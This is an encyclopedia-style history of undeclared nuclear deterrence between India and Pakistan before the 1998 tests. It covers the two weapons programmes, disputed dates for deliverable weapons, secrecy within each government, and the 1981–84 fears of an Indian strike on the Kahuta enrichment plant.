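# Undeclared nuclear deterrence between India and Pakistan before 1998

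## The rivalry and the idea of an undeclared deterrent

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. In undeclared nuclear deterrence, a state deters an enemy with nuclear weapons that it does not admit to having and may not have finished building. India and Pakistan are the usual example. For some years before May 1998, when both tested nuclear devices and declared themselves nuclear powers, each could probably have assembled a bomb at fairly short notice. Neither admitted having one, and neither could check what the other had. They came close to war more than once in those years without fighting one, and analysts still disagree about whether the hidden weapons were part of the reason.

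### Partition, Kashmir and three wars

British rule ended on 15 August 1947, when the subcontinent was divided into India, mainly Hindu, and Pakistan, a separate homeland for the region's Muslims. The partition was badly prepared. GPS Daily's *India and Pakistan* estimates that possibly more than a million people died and 15 million were displaced. Pakistan began with a western and an eastern wing, separated by India.

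Kashmir, in the northern mountains, had a mostly Muslim population and a Hindu ruler who wanted independence. Local uprisings and a raid by tribesmen from Pakistan drove him to ask India for troops, and India offered them on condition that Kashmir join India (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025). Pakistan does not recognise the letter of accession as a legal document, according to RNZ (2025), and the two new states went to war over Kashmir. A ceasefire under United Nations auspices took effect on 1 January 1949 and left Kashmir divided along the line where the armies stood. Its terms included a popular vote on Kashmir's future, which has never taken place.

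Pakistan tried to take the rest of Kashmir by force in August 1965. Seven weeks of fighting killed thousands of soldiers on each side without resolving the dispute. The third war, in 1971, began in East Pakistan, where Pakistan had sent troops to suppress an independence movement. Indian forces intervened, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. The following year the two governments signed the Simla Agreement, which established the Line of Control that still divides Kashmir, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict Between India and Pakistan*.

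The loss of the eastern wing left Pakistan facing a neighbour with a much larger population, economy and army. In a chapter on South Asia for Johnson and Lewis's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), the American foundation director George Perkovich described Pakistan as "conventionally overmatched" by India and said many Pakistanis saw a nuclear capability as a last-ditch deterrent against a country that had not fully accepted Pakistan's existence. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood presents the Indian view that India can meet most foreseeable threats with conventional forces, whereas Pakistan, "rightly or wrongly", believes its own are inferior and wants nuclear weapons as an equaliser. Most accounts of the crises therefore describe Pakistan as deterring India.

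### Two nuclear programmes

India's interest in a bomb had more to do with China than with Pakistan. China fought a border war with India in October 1962 and tested its first nuclear weapon two years later. The declassified American documents in Battle's *India and Pakistan*, a National Security Archive briefing book, show that India first looked for outside protection. In 1967 L. K. Jha, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, toured foreign capitals seeking a guarantee against Chinese nuclear attack. President Johnson and his defence secretary were sympathetic, but no agreement followed, partly because India concluded that such promises might not hold in a nuclear conflict. India also refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five powers keep their weapons and required every other member to do without. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a plutonium device and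 called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Foreign suppliers then withdrew much of the technical help its civilian programme had relied on. India did not test again for 24 years. Tellis (2001), in *India's Emerging Nuclear Posture*, describes this stance as keeping the option open, neither building an arsenal nor giving up the right to one.

Pakistan's programme grew out of the defeat of 1971. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had argued for a bomb since the mid-1960s, against a military ruler who thought it would be expensive and lose Pakistan its allies. The lost war discredited the army and brought Bhutto to power, and in January 1972 he gathered the country's nuclear scientists at Multan and told them to build a weapon. They began with plutonium, but Western governments grew unwilling to sell the necessary plant. In 1975 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, came home with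 stolen designs for uranium centrifuges, which offered a second route. Pakistan built its main enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. American officials tended to date the effort a little later. A State Department paper of 1983, which Battle reproduces, traces work on an explosive device to the period "soon after the 1974 Indian nuclear test". The two dates are compatible if the test gave urgency to a decision Bhutto had already taken. By 1983 the department had "unambiguous evidence" of a weapons programme, though it was less clear how far the programme had got.

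### From uranium or plutonium to a usable weapon

A nuclear bomb needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two practical choices are highly enriched uranium, which Pakistan used, and plutonium, which India used. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the necessary isotope, uranium-235. A centrifuge plant spins uranium gas to raise that share to around 90 per cent for a weapon. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel as it burns, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's conservative figures of 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium for a first weapon.

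To make a bomb from the material, workers have to convert it to metal and shape the metal into a core. They surround the core with a package of high explosives and electronics that squeezes it suddenly enough to start the reaction. The whole assembly is called a nuclear explosive device. Engineers can test much of this without any nuclear yield by firing the explosives around a substitute metal, which is called a cold test. A working device can still be too large or too delicate to fly. A weapon has to fit an aircraft or missile, survive the flight and go off where its owner intends. The aircraft needs modification, the crew needs training, and someone has to decide who guards the bomb and who may order its use.

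Levite and Dalton arrange these steps by how long a state would need to finish the job. The times are rough.

| What the state has | Time to a deliverable weapon |
|---|---|
| General nuclear technology, no weapons purpose | More than two years |
| A deliberate but reversible weapons option | More than six months |
| Fissile material production, basic weapon design, possible delivery vehicles | Three to six months |
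| Parts for a first crude device, improvised means of delivery | Weeks |
| Finished cores and explosive packages, stored apart | Hours to days |
| Assembled warheads on aircraft or missiles | None |

A government can stop at any of these rows except the last and still say that it has no bomb, though the claim becomes less convincing further down the table. If it has only enriched uranium in gas cylinders, it can claim to be making reactor fuel. If it keeps metal cores in one vault and explosive shells in another, it can truthfully say that no weapon exists, because nobody has assembled one. Levite and Dalton argue that a state that has made cores and components has arguably crossed the threshold, even if it has assembled and tested nothing. They place India and Pakistan at this stage in the 1990s, colloquially "a screwdriver turn away" from a bomb. Such a state differs from a nuclear power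 in its assembly time, the time it needs to turn stored components into a usable weapon. Even specialists are vague about how long this is. Levite and Dalton's chart allows weeks for the screwdriver stage, while their text allows hours or days for India and Pakistan.

Missiles and modified aircraft are large enough to find, but a finished core is small, and Perkovich concluded that neither country could ever be confident that the other had got rid of its own. A denial therefore rested on what was hardest for an opponent to check: whether the parts of a weapon existed and whether anyone had assembled them.

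### Latent, opaque, non-weaponized, recessed

A country has a latent nuclear capability if it has no assembled weapon but could produce one within a known or guessed time. Levite and Dalton use "latency" only for countries that acquired the technology with no thought of weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, uses it more broadly for unarmed countries with the potential to build a bomb. The broader sense suits South Asia, where both governments wanted the option of building one.

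An opaque programme is a weapons programme that a government denies or does not admit, though others believe it exists. Opacity differs from latency, which depends on what a government has rather than what it says. Israel neither confirms nor denies having the bomb but has probably had assembled ones since 1967, so Fuhrmann leaves it out of his latent cases. *Opacity in an era of transparency*, a thesis comparing Israel, India and Pakistan, finds that an ambiguous posture let such states avoid the costs and dangers of an open arms race, and that pressure from powerful patrons also restrained them. Pakistan's patron for much of this period was the United States, which could withhold aid.

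Non-weaponized deterrence rests on the ability to build nuclear weapons quickly, with none assembled or deployed. The phrase can describe the situation between India and Pakistan, but Perkovich also used it for an arrangement he wanted the two governments to agree on and verify. Recessed deterrence is an Indian term for a deterrent whose owner keeps the warheads unassembled, or apart from their aircraft and missiles, until it needs them. Its best-known exponent, the Indian air commodore turned strategist Jasjit Singh, held that the country must be able to deploy an arsenal "within a defined time-frame" and use it effectively.

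Ghoshal (2016), in *India's Recessed Deterrence Posture*, complains that people often confuse recessed deterrence with non-weaponized deterrence. On Ghoshal's account, a state with a recessed deterrent has developed warheads but not mated them to delivery vehicles, whereas a state practising non-weaponized deterrence has gathered the material and technology but never completed a warhead. However, Ghoshal also allows recessed warheads to be completely unassembled in peacetime, so both states could have the same components in storage. The remaining difference is mostly organisational. *Recessed Deterrence in South Asia* (2023) stresses that command systems, plans and procedures must stay intact while the warheads are disassembled. A country with cores in storage but no plan for using them would therefore have a non-weaponized deterrent rather than a recessed one.

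Tellis classifies these postures differently again. He uses "recessed deterrent" for a capability that stops short of a standing nuclear force, and "force-in-being" for separately stored warhead components with dedicated aircraft or missiles, the posture he saw India adopting after 1998. These distinctions would have been little help to an Indian or Pakistani intelligence officer before the 1998 tests, who saw no warheads in any of these cases and had to guess how long it would take the other side to ready a weapon.

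### Three questions for each crisis

India and Pakistan fought three wars in the 24 years after independence and no full-scale war between 1971 and the tests of 1998. It is tempting to give the bomb the credit. William Martel and William Pendley, in the closing chapter of Johnson and Lewis's volume, argue that nuclear proliferation has probably limited conflict between the two. But governments also back away from war because the army is not ready or an ally objects, and quite often they never meant to attack at all. A claim that an undeclared weapon prevented a particular war needs a yes to each of these:

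1. Did the opponent believe at the time that a usable weapon existed?
2. Did a threat reach it before it decided?
3. Did it then choose differently because of that threat?

An undeclared weapon can deter an opponent who is unsure that it exists. Suppose the opponent puts the chance that a usable bomb exists at *q*, the chance that its owner would use it at *u*, the damage at *C* and the gain from attacking at *G*. The opponent can expect to lose more than it gains by attacking whenever *q* × *u* × *C* is greater than *G*. If *C* is the loss of a city or two, this can hold even when *q* is quite small. Fuhrmann argues more generally that an unlikely threat may still deter if the potential damage is high, and calls the effect of such uncertainty "deterrence by doubt".

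An opponent that feels sure no assembled bomb exists is harder to frighten. The defender can still threaten to finish a weapon and use it later in the war, or to become an open nuclear power in response to an attack. Writers have argued since the 1980s over whether such threats are enough. The disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell thought that the ability to rebuild dismantled arsenals could replace the arsenals themselves, while Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, thought that this would invite instability. Fuhrmann takes a position between them, and much of his caution concerns delay. A short war may be over before the bomb is ready, and leaders give less weight to harm that would come later. The attacker may also destroy the nuclear plants first, in a preventive strike meant to stop the defender from acquiring a capability later. A pre-emptive strike answers an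 attack that seems imminent, though many documents of the 1980s use "pre-emptive" for both. An opponent that expects the bomb to be built whatever it does gains little by holding back, so a latent capability can provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent.

The timing of a threat matters because a warning that arrives after troops have begun to withdraw cannot explain the withdrawal. Fuhrmann allows that a threat need not be stated and that merely possessing the technology can serve as a warning. That is reasonable as theory but too loose to use as a test, because almost every crisis would meet it. A dated message, or an intelligence report that can be shown to have reached the decision-makers, is much better evidence. In third-party signalling, a state shows nuclear preparations to an outside power so that it will restrain the opponent. Sood, writing mainly about later crises, sees Pakistan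 doing this with the United States. India might then hold back under American pressure without having received any threat itself.

The 1991 Gulf War shows that believing an opponent may have a nuclear weapon is not always enough to deter an attack. Iraq had no bomb, but Fuhrmann reports that General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led coalition, feared it might have one and might use it on his troops as they crossed the desert. Fuhrmann uses the episode to illustrate the effect of doubt, but the coalition still began its ground war on 24 February. In South Asia, where the attacks in question did not happen, the main risk is crediting deterrence with preventing attacks that no government intended to make. Showing that a government was deterred requires evidence that it had a real plan to attack and evidence of why it dropped the plan.

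## What India and Pakistan could have built, and by when

Writers who disagree about when India or Pakistan got the bomb are often dating different stages of development. In *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey* (2014), the political scientist Gaurav Kampani distinguishes a nuclear device from a weapon that an aircraft or missile can deliver. An operational force also needs trained crews, arming codes, plans and a chain of command. India exploded a device in 1974 but, by Kampani's account, had no operational weapons until 1999, so the date for India can vary by 25 years depending on the definition. The dates for Pakistan are closer together, but the evidence for them is weaker.

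### Pakistan, 1979 to 1985

In April 1978 CIA analysts, who were considering only plutonium, judged that even a very crude Pakistani device was probably many years off. By December they had learned from European intelligence that Pakistan was building a uranium enrichment plant. In January 1979 an Indian official told American diplomats that Pakistan could have a weapon in two or three months, while the State Department thought it would take three to five years. In March the department's analysts predicted that the plant would begin to produce enough material for a weapons programme by 1983.

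In 1979 Pakistan was still building its enrichment plant at Kahuta and had no known stock of highly enriched uranium. A revisionist case can still be made for treating it as a nuclear state from about that year, roughly a decade before most histories do. Pakistan had by then bought critical enrichment technology abroad, and Pakistani writers were arguing that even an unfinished programme gave the country some protection. Indian Prime Minister Morarji Desai told an American diplomat that year that if he found Pakistan ready to test a bomb, he would act at once to "smash it". This is good evidence that India had begun to reckon with a future Pakistani bomb, but poor evidence that Pakistan could have built one at the time.

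Abdul Sattar, a former foreign minister of Pakistan, has dated the country's first device to 1983, which agrees with the American forecast for Kahuta. But Sattar was a diplomat, and by "device" he could have meant anything from a design that had passed a cold test to a bomb ready for assembly. In April 1984 A. Q. Khan told an Urdu newspaper that Pakistan could produce weapons-grade uranium, and in June the American senator Alan Cranston said Pakistan could make several weapons a year. Neither man was neutral, since Khan ran the enrichment project and Cranston was attacking the State Department for complacency.

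Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, says that by 1984 Pakistan already had a large bomb that a C-130 could deliver. He used to work in the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, so he is better placed than most witnesses. But Pakistan only set up that organisation after the 1998 tests, so his knowledge of 1984 is presumably second-hand.

In *Perception, Politics and Security in South Asia*, Chari, Cheema and Cohen (2003) give some credence to the idea of Pakistan using the C-130, a slow American-built transport plane, to deliver a nuclear weapon. Pakistan had dropped drums of napalm from C-130s on remote Himalayan posts in 1971, and the region's air bases are so close to its cities that a transport might get through in a surprise attack. Its chances would be very low against a distant target or an air defence system already on high alert, as Pakistan would have had to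 expect in a crisis.

According to Neerja Chowdhury's *Why Rajiv Gandhi Decided On Nuclear Weapons* (2023), President Reagan told the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, in October 1985 that Pakistan had already made a bomb. Reagan's administration later certified to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Gandhi asked S. K. Singh, his envoy in Islamabad, to find out what he could about the Kahuta plant. Singh told Chowdhury that he set up a roadside barber's shop nearby to collect workers' hair, and that traces in the hair showed the plant was handling enriched uranium. Hair cannot show whether anyone has shaped the uranium into a core, so the traces could confirm only part of what Reagan had said, though Singh took them as confirmation.

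### Pakistan, 1986 to 1990

By the autumn of 1986, estimates of how long Pakistan would need to assemble a bomb had fallen to weeks or less. One American official thought it could do so within two weeks, and another source said it was "two screwdriver turns" away. Neither estimate included fitting the bomb to an aircraft. The American Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Pakistan had detonated a high-explosive device between 18 and 21 September as part of its work on a bomb, its second such test that year. Chari and colleagues, who interviewed almost every participant in the 1990 crisis they could reach, accept that by 1987 both Pakistan and India could produce a crude device if they had to. They think both countries then refrained for several years from turning this ability into weapons.

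Indian officials received more precise information in the spring of 1988. *India's Nuclear Proliferation Policy*, a later book by Kampani, describes evidence confirming that Pakistan had at least three devices of 15 to 20 kilotons, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and that China had supplied a design it had tested in 1966. Pakistan stopped producing weapons-grade material in July 1989 under American pressure and resumed after the 1990 crisis. The pause would have limited the number of bombs Pakistan could build but left intact any cores it already had.

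The most exact date for when Pakistan could deliver a bomb comes from a Pakistani history of the programme that Chari and colleagues summarise. According to this history, the Pakistan Air Force and the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission spent eight months working out how to deliver a bomb by air. They carried out a mock test with a weapon fitted to an aircraft on 27 July 1990, some weeks after the Kashmir crisis had ended. Nobody has independently confirmed the account, and it is hard to reconcile with the disputed reports that Pakistan prepared nuclear-armed aircraft in May. If it is right, Pakistan went through the crisis with devices it was still learning to deliver, and Feroz Khan's C-130 bomb of 1984 was at most an improvised option.

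### India's search for an aircraft

Indira Gandhi froze India's programme after the hostile foreign reaction to its 1974 nuclear test. Desai, who succeeded her in 1977, opposed nuclear explosives but verbally approved a more compact version of the device, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online history that relies here on the Indian journalist Raj Chengappa. Work on a larger reactor for producing plutonium began the same year. In 1978 Desai approved the purchase of four squadrons of Jaguar attack aircraft from Britain. The Archive describes them as the first Indian aircraft suitable for delivering nuclear weapons.

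India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) tried out the Jaguar in the early 1980s and found it unsuitable because there was too little room between the ground and the bomb's container. The CIA had already judged in *Indian Nuclear Policies in the 1980s* (1981) that India's delivery technology lagged behind its nuclear skills, although that judgment concerned a deterrent against China, whose main cities are much farther from India than Pakistan's.

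DRDO turned next to the Mirage 2000, which India bought from France in the mid-1980s. The scientists had developed the bomb without reference to any aircraft, and air force officers told Kampani that it was too long. Its size and weight upset the Mirage's balance, a particular worry at take-off as the nose came up. One officer thought a skilled Mirage pilot could have managed it, "but not just any pilot". Engineers also needed access to the manufacturer's computer codes before the aircraft could arm and release the bomb, and they feared that the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion would disrupt the Mirage's flight-control computers. Until 1994 DRDO worked with a single modified aircraft and a single test pilot. A senior officer recalled that in the early 1990s the air force was thinking of one-way missions.

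Kampani concludes that India could not deliver a nuclear weapon reliably until 1994 or 1995. Outlook India's *India Had Nukes And Delivery System In 1994* gives much the same date. Their agreement lends the date some support, but both accounts depend on anonymous insiders, some of whom may be the same people.

Missiles did not give India an earlier way to deliver a nuclear weapon. India first flew the Prithvi, with a range of 150 kilometres, in February 1988 and the longer-range Agni in May 1989, but a test flight does not show that a missile can carry a nuclear warhead. Kampani found evidence of modified missile warheads only for 1996–97, and could not tell whether they were reliable. When the historian Jayita Sarkar objected that his article neglected missiles, Kampani answered that those of the early 1990s were too short in range and too unreliable to deliver nuclear weapons.

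The political order to build weapons came late as well. In the autumn of 1985 a committee under General K. Sundarji, then a vice chief in the armed forces, estimated that India could have a hundred warheads and missiles within seven years for 70 billion rupees. Rajiv Gandhi seems to have given some verbal instructions around that time, and according to Chowdhury he sped up the programme after early 1987. He gave the formal order on 18 March 1989, when he told his defence secretary, Naresh Chandra, to build the weapons at the end of an air show near Delhi. Chandra then took charge of both the bomb and the missiles.

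### The case for an Indian arsenal in 1990

Some well-informed people believed that India had a working deterrent a year after that order. K. Subrahmanyam, a former official and the country's best-known nuclear strategist, wrote that India's first deterrent came into existence in early 1990. George Perkovich, in his 1999 history of the Indian bomb, reported that between 1988 and 1990 India readied at least two dozen weapons for quick assembly. The air force could then have dispersed them to its bases for retaliatory attacks on Pakistan.

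The second report is less independent of the first than it looks. As Chari and colleagues point out, Perkovich's sources for the two dozen weapons were Subrahmanyam himself and one unnamed interviewee. Subrahmanyam also told Chowdhury that officials first formally informed him of India's bomb in July 1990. He may have learned a good deal informally before then, but in *Narasimha Rao and the Bomb* (2004) he placed himself on the periphery of nuclear decisions. Based on what Rao had told him, that article credits Rajiv Gandhi with ordering the weapon's assembly and Narasimha Rao, prime minister from 1991 to 1996, with making the arsenal operational.

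B. G. Deshmukh was much closer to the decisions, as principal secretary to the prime minister during the 1990 crisis. He wrote in 1994 that Rajiv Gandhi had told the defence establishment to plan for any foreign attack on the basis that India had no nuclear weapons. If Pakistan used one, the service chiefs were to go "full steam ahead" and dismember the country by conventional means. But India was still hiding its programme when Deshmukh wrote, so any loyal official would have denied that it had weapons. Chengappa, who published after the 1998 tests and had no such secret to protect, reached a similar conclusion. An unnamed senior official told him that India could have finished assembling a bomb in 1990 but was far from ready to deliver it.

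Chengappa added that in an emergency India could have pushed a bomb off a fighter, as the United States did in the 1940s. Chari and colleagues object that the United States dropped the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs from a specially modified bomber after exhaustive trials of the aircraft. Their interviews with people who held authority during the crisis also indicated that India had no deliverable weapon. They suspect that the story of two dozen bombs was either disinformation or an honest mistake by people who were less well informed than they seemed.

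Most of these statements fit together if India had the parts for some number of bombs in early 1990 but no reliable way to drop one. Remarks by V. P. Singh, who became prime minister in December 1989, support this reading. In July 1990 he set up a committee on the bomb "now that we had got it", yet he also told Chowdhury that his government emphasized having an operational one. The dispersal of bombs to air bases is the hardest part of Perkovich's report to accept, because according to Kampani's book the scientists had not shown their prototype to the air force by the time of the crisis. The figure of two dozen may be right as a count of components, but nobody has produced a document or a named participant to support it.

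### Device, weapon and force

The table applies the three definitions to the two crisis years. The judgements about Pakistan are the less certain ones.

| Standard | Pakistan, early 1987 | Pakistan, spring 1990 | India, early 1987 | India, spring 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A device that engineers could assemble | Probably, in about two weeks or less | Yes, perhaps three or more | Yes, in crude form | Yes; number disputed |
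| A weapon that an aircraft could deliver | Unproven; at best a large bomb in a C-130 | Unproven; first mock test reported in July | No | Very unlikely before 1994–95 |
| An operational force | No evidence | No evidence | No | No; planning with the air force began in 1999 |

India and Pakistan were both nuclear-capable in the crises of 1987 and May 1990 if the measure is devices. But it is reasonable to conclude that neither had a deliverable weapon in 1987, and possibly not in May 1990 either. Assembly time covers only the bomb itself, so India could have been days from completing a device but still years from being able to deliver it.

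### Secrecy inside each government

Kampani blames secrecy for most of India's delay. Indian leaders feared the United States would press them to give up the programme if it came into the open. In the early 1990s they also feared Washington would block support from the International Monetary Fund, which India's economy badly needed. They therefore left the work to a small network of scientists and civil servants who avoided putting anything on paper. Kampani's *Author's Response to H-Diplo* (2014) describes officials drawing up plans in pencil, so that their staff would pay no attention, and destroying them soon after the meeting.

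India kept its nuclear work secret, but this made the programme less competent, because nobody could give different organisations parts of the problem to solve at the same time without telling them what it was. The clearest result was the bomb that did not fit the Mirage. Kampani notes that the air force had rewritten the Jaguar's computer codes, which took about five years, and could have started on the Mirage much earlier if asked. In the spring of 1990 the nuclear chain of command consisted of the prime minister, his principal secretary and the scientific adviser to the defence minister. They had no contingency plan for a nuclear attack and no written procedure for responding to one.

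India's armed forces learned very little about the weapons programme. In 1985 Subrahmanyam proposed to Rao, then defence minister, that Sundarji prepare a course on nuclear strategy for officers, and Rao replied "not yet". By the summer of 1999, during the limited war with Pakistan over the Kargil heights in Kashmir, four people at Air Headquarters knew of the programme. The air force had a few modified Mirages but did not know what types of bomb existed, how many there were or what it was supposed to do with them. Outlook India's sources maintained that the service involved did know about the weapons, which is consistent with this account if they meant only the service's chief and three colleagues.

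After the Kargil war, the Indian government appointed the Kargil Review Committee, chaired by Subrahmanyam, and gave it wide access to secret documents. The committee found that successive prime ministers had confided in the scientific adviser and in some, but not all, heads of the Atomic Energy Commission. They had told neither the chiefs of staff nor senior cabinet ministers. The Indian army was "in the dark" about its own country's capability, whereas Pakistan's army had custody of that country's weapons and knew what it had. Three former Indian army chiefs complained to the committee about this.

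Kampani argues that distrust of soldiers does not explain why India's civilian leaders kept the military out of nuclear planning, since they kept other civilians out just as firmly. V. P. Singh had been defence minister during Brasstacks, but he learned how advanced the programme was only after he became prime minister, when worried scientists persuaded the president to have him briefed. At least three prime ministers of the 1990s seemed so uninterested that officials briefed their principal secretaries instead. A senior defence official told Kampani that the service chiefs were trustworthy but that their staff and drivers might be spies. After India declared itself a nuclear power in 1998, the same civilian leadership readily brought the military into nuclear planning, which would be odd if distrust had been the cause.

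Sarkar thought Kampani's explanation was too simple and suggested that lack of money and Western export controls also slowed India down. Kampani replied that the government funded its nuclear and defence scientists generously and that export controls had not stopped India from buying two squadrons of Mirages. Sarkar also objected that nobody can check anonymous interviews, which is harder to answer. Kampani agrees that archives would be better, but India stopped declassifying even routine defence records from the late 1950s onward, and much about the nuclear programme was never written down. Air force officers have a motive for blaming the scientists who shut them out, but their account of the Mirage is specific and unflattering to India, and the committee's findings support the claim that hardly anyone knew.

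Pakistan's army had controlled the nuclear programme since General Zia's coup of 1977 and kept its secrets from civilians. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Benazir Bhutto, who became prime minister in December 1988, relied on American officials' briefings in February and June 1989 for her knowledge of it. An elected leader who wanted to reassure India about Pakistan's bomb would first have had to ask Washington about the state of the programme.

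### What each side believed

Outsiders tended to overrate India's ability to field nuclear weapons. By the early 1990s American policymakers generally assumed that India could field them and had chosen not to on principle. Kampani's findings suggest that the obstacles were mostly technical and organisational.

Pakistani officials also overestimated India's nuclear capability, and had done so for longer. Chari and colleagues report that many in the Pakistani security establishment have always believed that India secretly acquired nuclear weapons in the 1970s. General Aslam Beg, who commanded the Pakistani army during the 1990 crisis, later said that India had 60 or 70 devices by 1989 and 200 by 2001. His figure for 1989 is at least two and a half times the highest number that any Indian source has offered. Beg credited Pakistan with only 30 weapons after ten years of production. He certainly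 knew the Pakistani total, but he has been the leading advocate of the view that Pakistan's bomb deterred India several times, and a large Indian arsenal would make that deterrence more impressive. His figures for India are therefore more useful as evidence of what Pakistani officers were ready to believe than as estimates of India's arsenal.

The Indian officials who spoke to Chari and colleagues made the opposite error. None seems to have thought in 1990 that Pakistan had several devices or could deliver them effectively. They also believed that India could absorb a Pakistani nuclear strike and still destroy Pakistan with conventional forces. Their doubt that Pakistan had several devices is hard to reconcile with intelligence from 1988 that put the number at three or more. Secrecy may again explain the discrepancy. The Kargil Review Committee found that prime ministers kept the intelligence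 services and the nuclear weapons establishment in "watertight compartments". The government had also changed hands in December 1989. Alternatively, officials could have accepted that the three devices existed but doubted that any Pakistani aircraft could carry one. Chari and colleagues argue that Washington unintentionally made the Pakistani bomb more credible in New Delhi by repeatedly warning about Pakistan's progress.

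The mistakes affected what each government built. According to the Pakistani history that Chari and colleagues cite, the air force began its eight-month delivery exercise after Pakistan "confirmed" in 1988 that India had perfected nuclear delivery on its Soviet-supplied MiG-23 and MiG-27 fighters. No Indian account mentions nuclear-armed MiGs, and in 1988 DRDO was still looking for an aircraft that could take off safely with its bomb.

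## The 1984 fear of an Indian strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant

In the summer of 1984, American intelligence officers thought that India might soon bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. No attack came, and some Pakistanis count this as the first time their nuclear programme deterred India. But the Americans estimated that Pakistan was still at least two years from having enough uranium for a weapon, and the programme was the reason India might have attacked.

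### Threats and contingency plans, 1979–81

In June 1979, Morarji Desai spoke of smashing a Pakistani bomb during a relaxed talk with the American ambassador, Robert Goheen. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, Desai meant to take General Zia, Pakistan's military ruler, at his word for the time being. But he had recently told Pakistan's foreign secretary that India would "smash" Pakistan if it tried any tricks. Pakistan had therefore received an explicit Indian threat before Kahuta was running. Desai lost office the following month, and nothing in the telegram suggests he had a military plan.

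India may already have missed its best chance to strike. Joshi, who studies Indian nuclear policy, writes that Indian leaders did not know of A. Q. Khan's hunt for enrichment technology until 1979. With earlier knowledge, they could have acted while the programme was young and India's conventional superiority was unchallenged. By the early summer of 1981 the State Department thought Pakistan could probably produce a workable device once it had enough fissile material. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that the department did not expect Kahuta to supply that much before 1983.

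On 7 June 1981 Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a reactor in Iraq. The raid gave India an example to follow, but it also worried Indian officials, because days later the United States announced plans to sell F-16s to Pakistan. The CIA's *Indian Reactions to Nuclear Developments in Pakistan* (1981), an estimate agreed among the American intelligence agencies that September, describes senior Indian officials as genuinely alarmed. If India bombed Pakistan's nuclear plants, Pakistan could send F-16s against India's, and Indian air defences could not adequately stop them. Neo Network's *Documents reveal how India tracked Pakistan's nuclear device* cites Indian evidence of the same anxiety, a 1981 brief in which the Indian embassy in Washington worried about the American aid package, including its F-16s.

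In July 1981, according to the estimate, a senior Indian defence official said that India had contingency plans for a surprise attack late that year, with border skirmishes as the pretext, but had not decided to carry them out. W. P. S. Sidhu, in Brookings' *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta*, adds that the air force studied such a raid the same year. Air forces study many attacks that their governments never order, however, and India was also preparing to answer a Pakistani nuclear test with one of its own. It had begun digging a test shaft in the Thar Desert in February, and by May it was preparing a 40-kiloton test to follow about a week after any Pakistani one. The American analysts believed that India did not intend at that stage to stop Pakistan from testing, so Desai's threat had evidently not become Indian policy.

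Kahuta was an inviting target. The analysts expected that the shock of nearby explosions would probably make the spinning centrifuges destroy themselves. A raid would release no dangerous radioactive material, and Pakistan would need several years to replace the equipment and produce highly enriched uranium. Its plutonium reprocessing plants had heavy concrete shielding and would be harder to destroy. Its power reactor at Karachi would be much more dangerous to bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) describes a 1981 study by Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, which found that blowing a hole in the reactor could release enough radioactive iodine to cause heavy casualties from thyroid cancer.

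A raid would also be useful only if it came early. The analysts reasoned that once Pakistan had stockpiled weapons material, bombing its plants would no longer solve India's problem. India would therefore have to choose between destroying the plants before then and accepting a probable nuclear arms race. In the meantime, Kahuta was advanced enough to alarm India but had not yet given Pakistan a weapon that could protect it.

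The forecasts of 1981 were mostly reassuring. According to the estimate, Indira Gandhi, who had returned as prime minister in 1980, might in an extreme case order a strike that October or November, but India was likely to wait and see for the next 12 to 24 months. Much would depend on whether she was willing to build an Indian bomb. If she was, she had less need to destroy Pakistan's plants and risk bringing in China. In a separate paper on Indian nuclear policy that same month, the CIA judged more firmly that the strike option would probably never go beyond contingency planning. India got about 60 per cent of its imported oil from the Persian Gulf, and the producers there might boycott a country that had attacked fellow Muslims. In a general war, however, the CIA had no doubt that India would hit the nuclear sites.

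### The American warnings of 1984

The warning for which 1984 is remembered takes up a few sentences in a monthly survey of possible crises around the world. David McManis, the intelligence officer responsible for warning, sent it to the director of the CIA on 6 August. McManis (1984), in *Monthly Warning and Forecast Meetings for July 1984*, called an Indian strike "a near-term possibility" and thought recent tension between the two countries could be a precursor to one. He judged that Pakistan would almost certainly retaliate against Indian nuclear facilities, that full-scale war would probably follow, and that the United States might get very little further warning.

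McManis wrote in the same memorandum that, by the best American technical estimate, Pakistan could not produce a significant quantity of weapons material for at least two years. But he added that Gandhi's intelligence advisers had apparently told her that Pakistan already had enough for a small number of weapons, or was accumulating it. If so, she was under pressure to act against a capability that, in the American view, did not yet exist. She might also have concluded that it was already too late for a raid to remove the danger.

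Some of the intelligence behind the warning soon leaked. After a secret CIA briefing on 13 September, alarmed senators spoke to ABC News. In the network's report, preserved in the CIA's *DCI's Thursday Evening Meeting with Bud McFarlane* (1984), a senior intelligence source denied that the agency had given any special warning of an imminent attack. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later dated a very similar briefing and broadcast to April 1981, probably by mistake. On 15 September the *New York Times* reported that, according to a sensitive source, some of Gandhi's senior aides had recommended an attack on Kahuta earlier that year. In *Was This Intelligence Source Silenced by Media Exposure?*, a newspaper column criticising the leak, Irvine (1985) noted that India then put officials in the prime minister's office under surveillance and arrested several for passing secrets to foreigners. The arrests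 make it more plausible that someone close to Gandhi had reported such advice, but they do not show that she took it.

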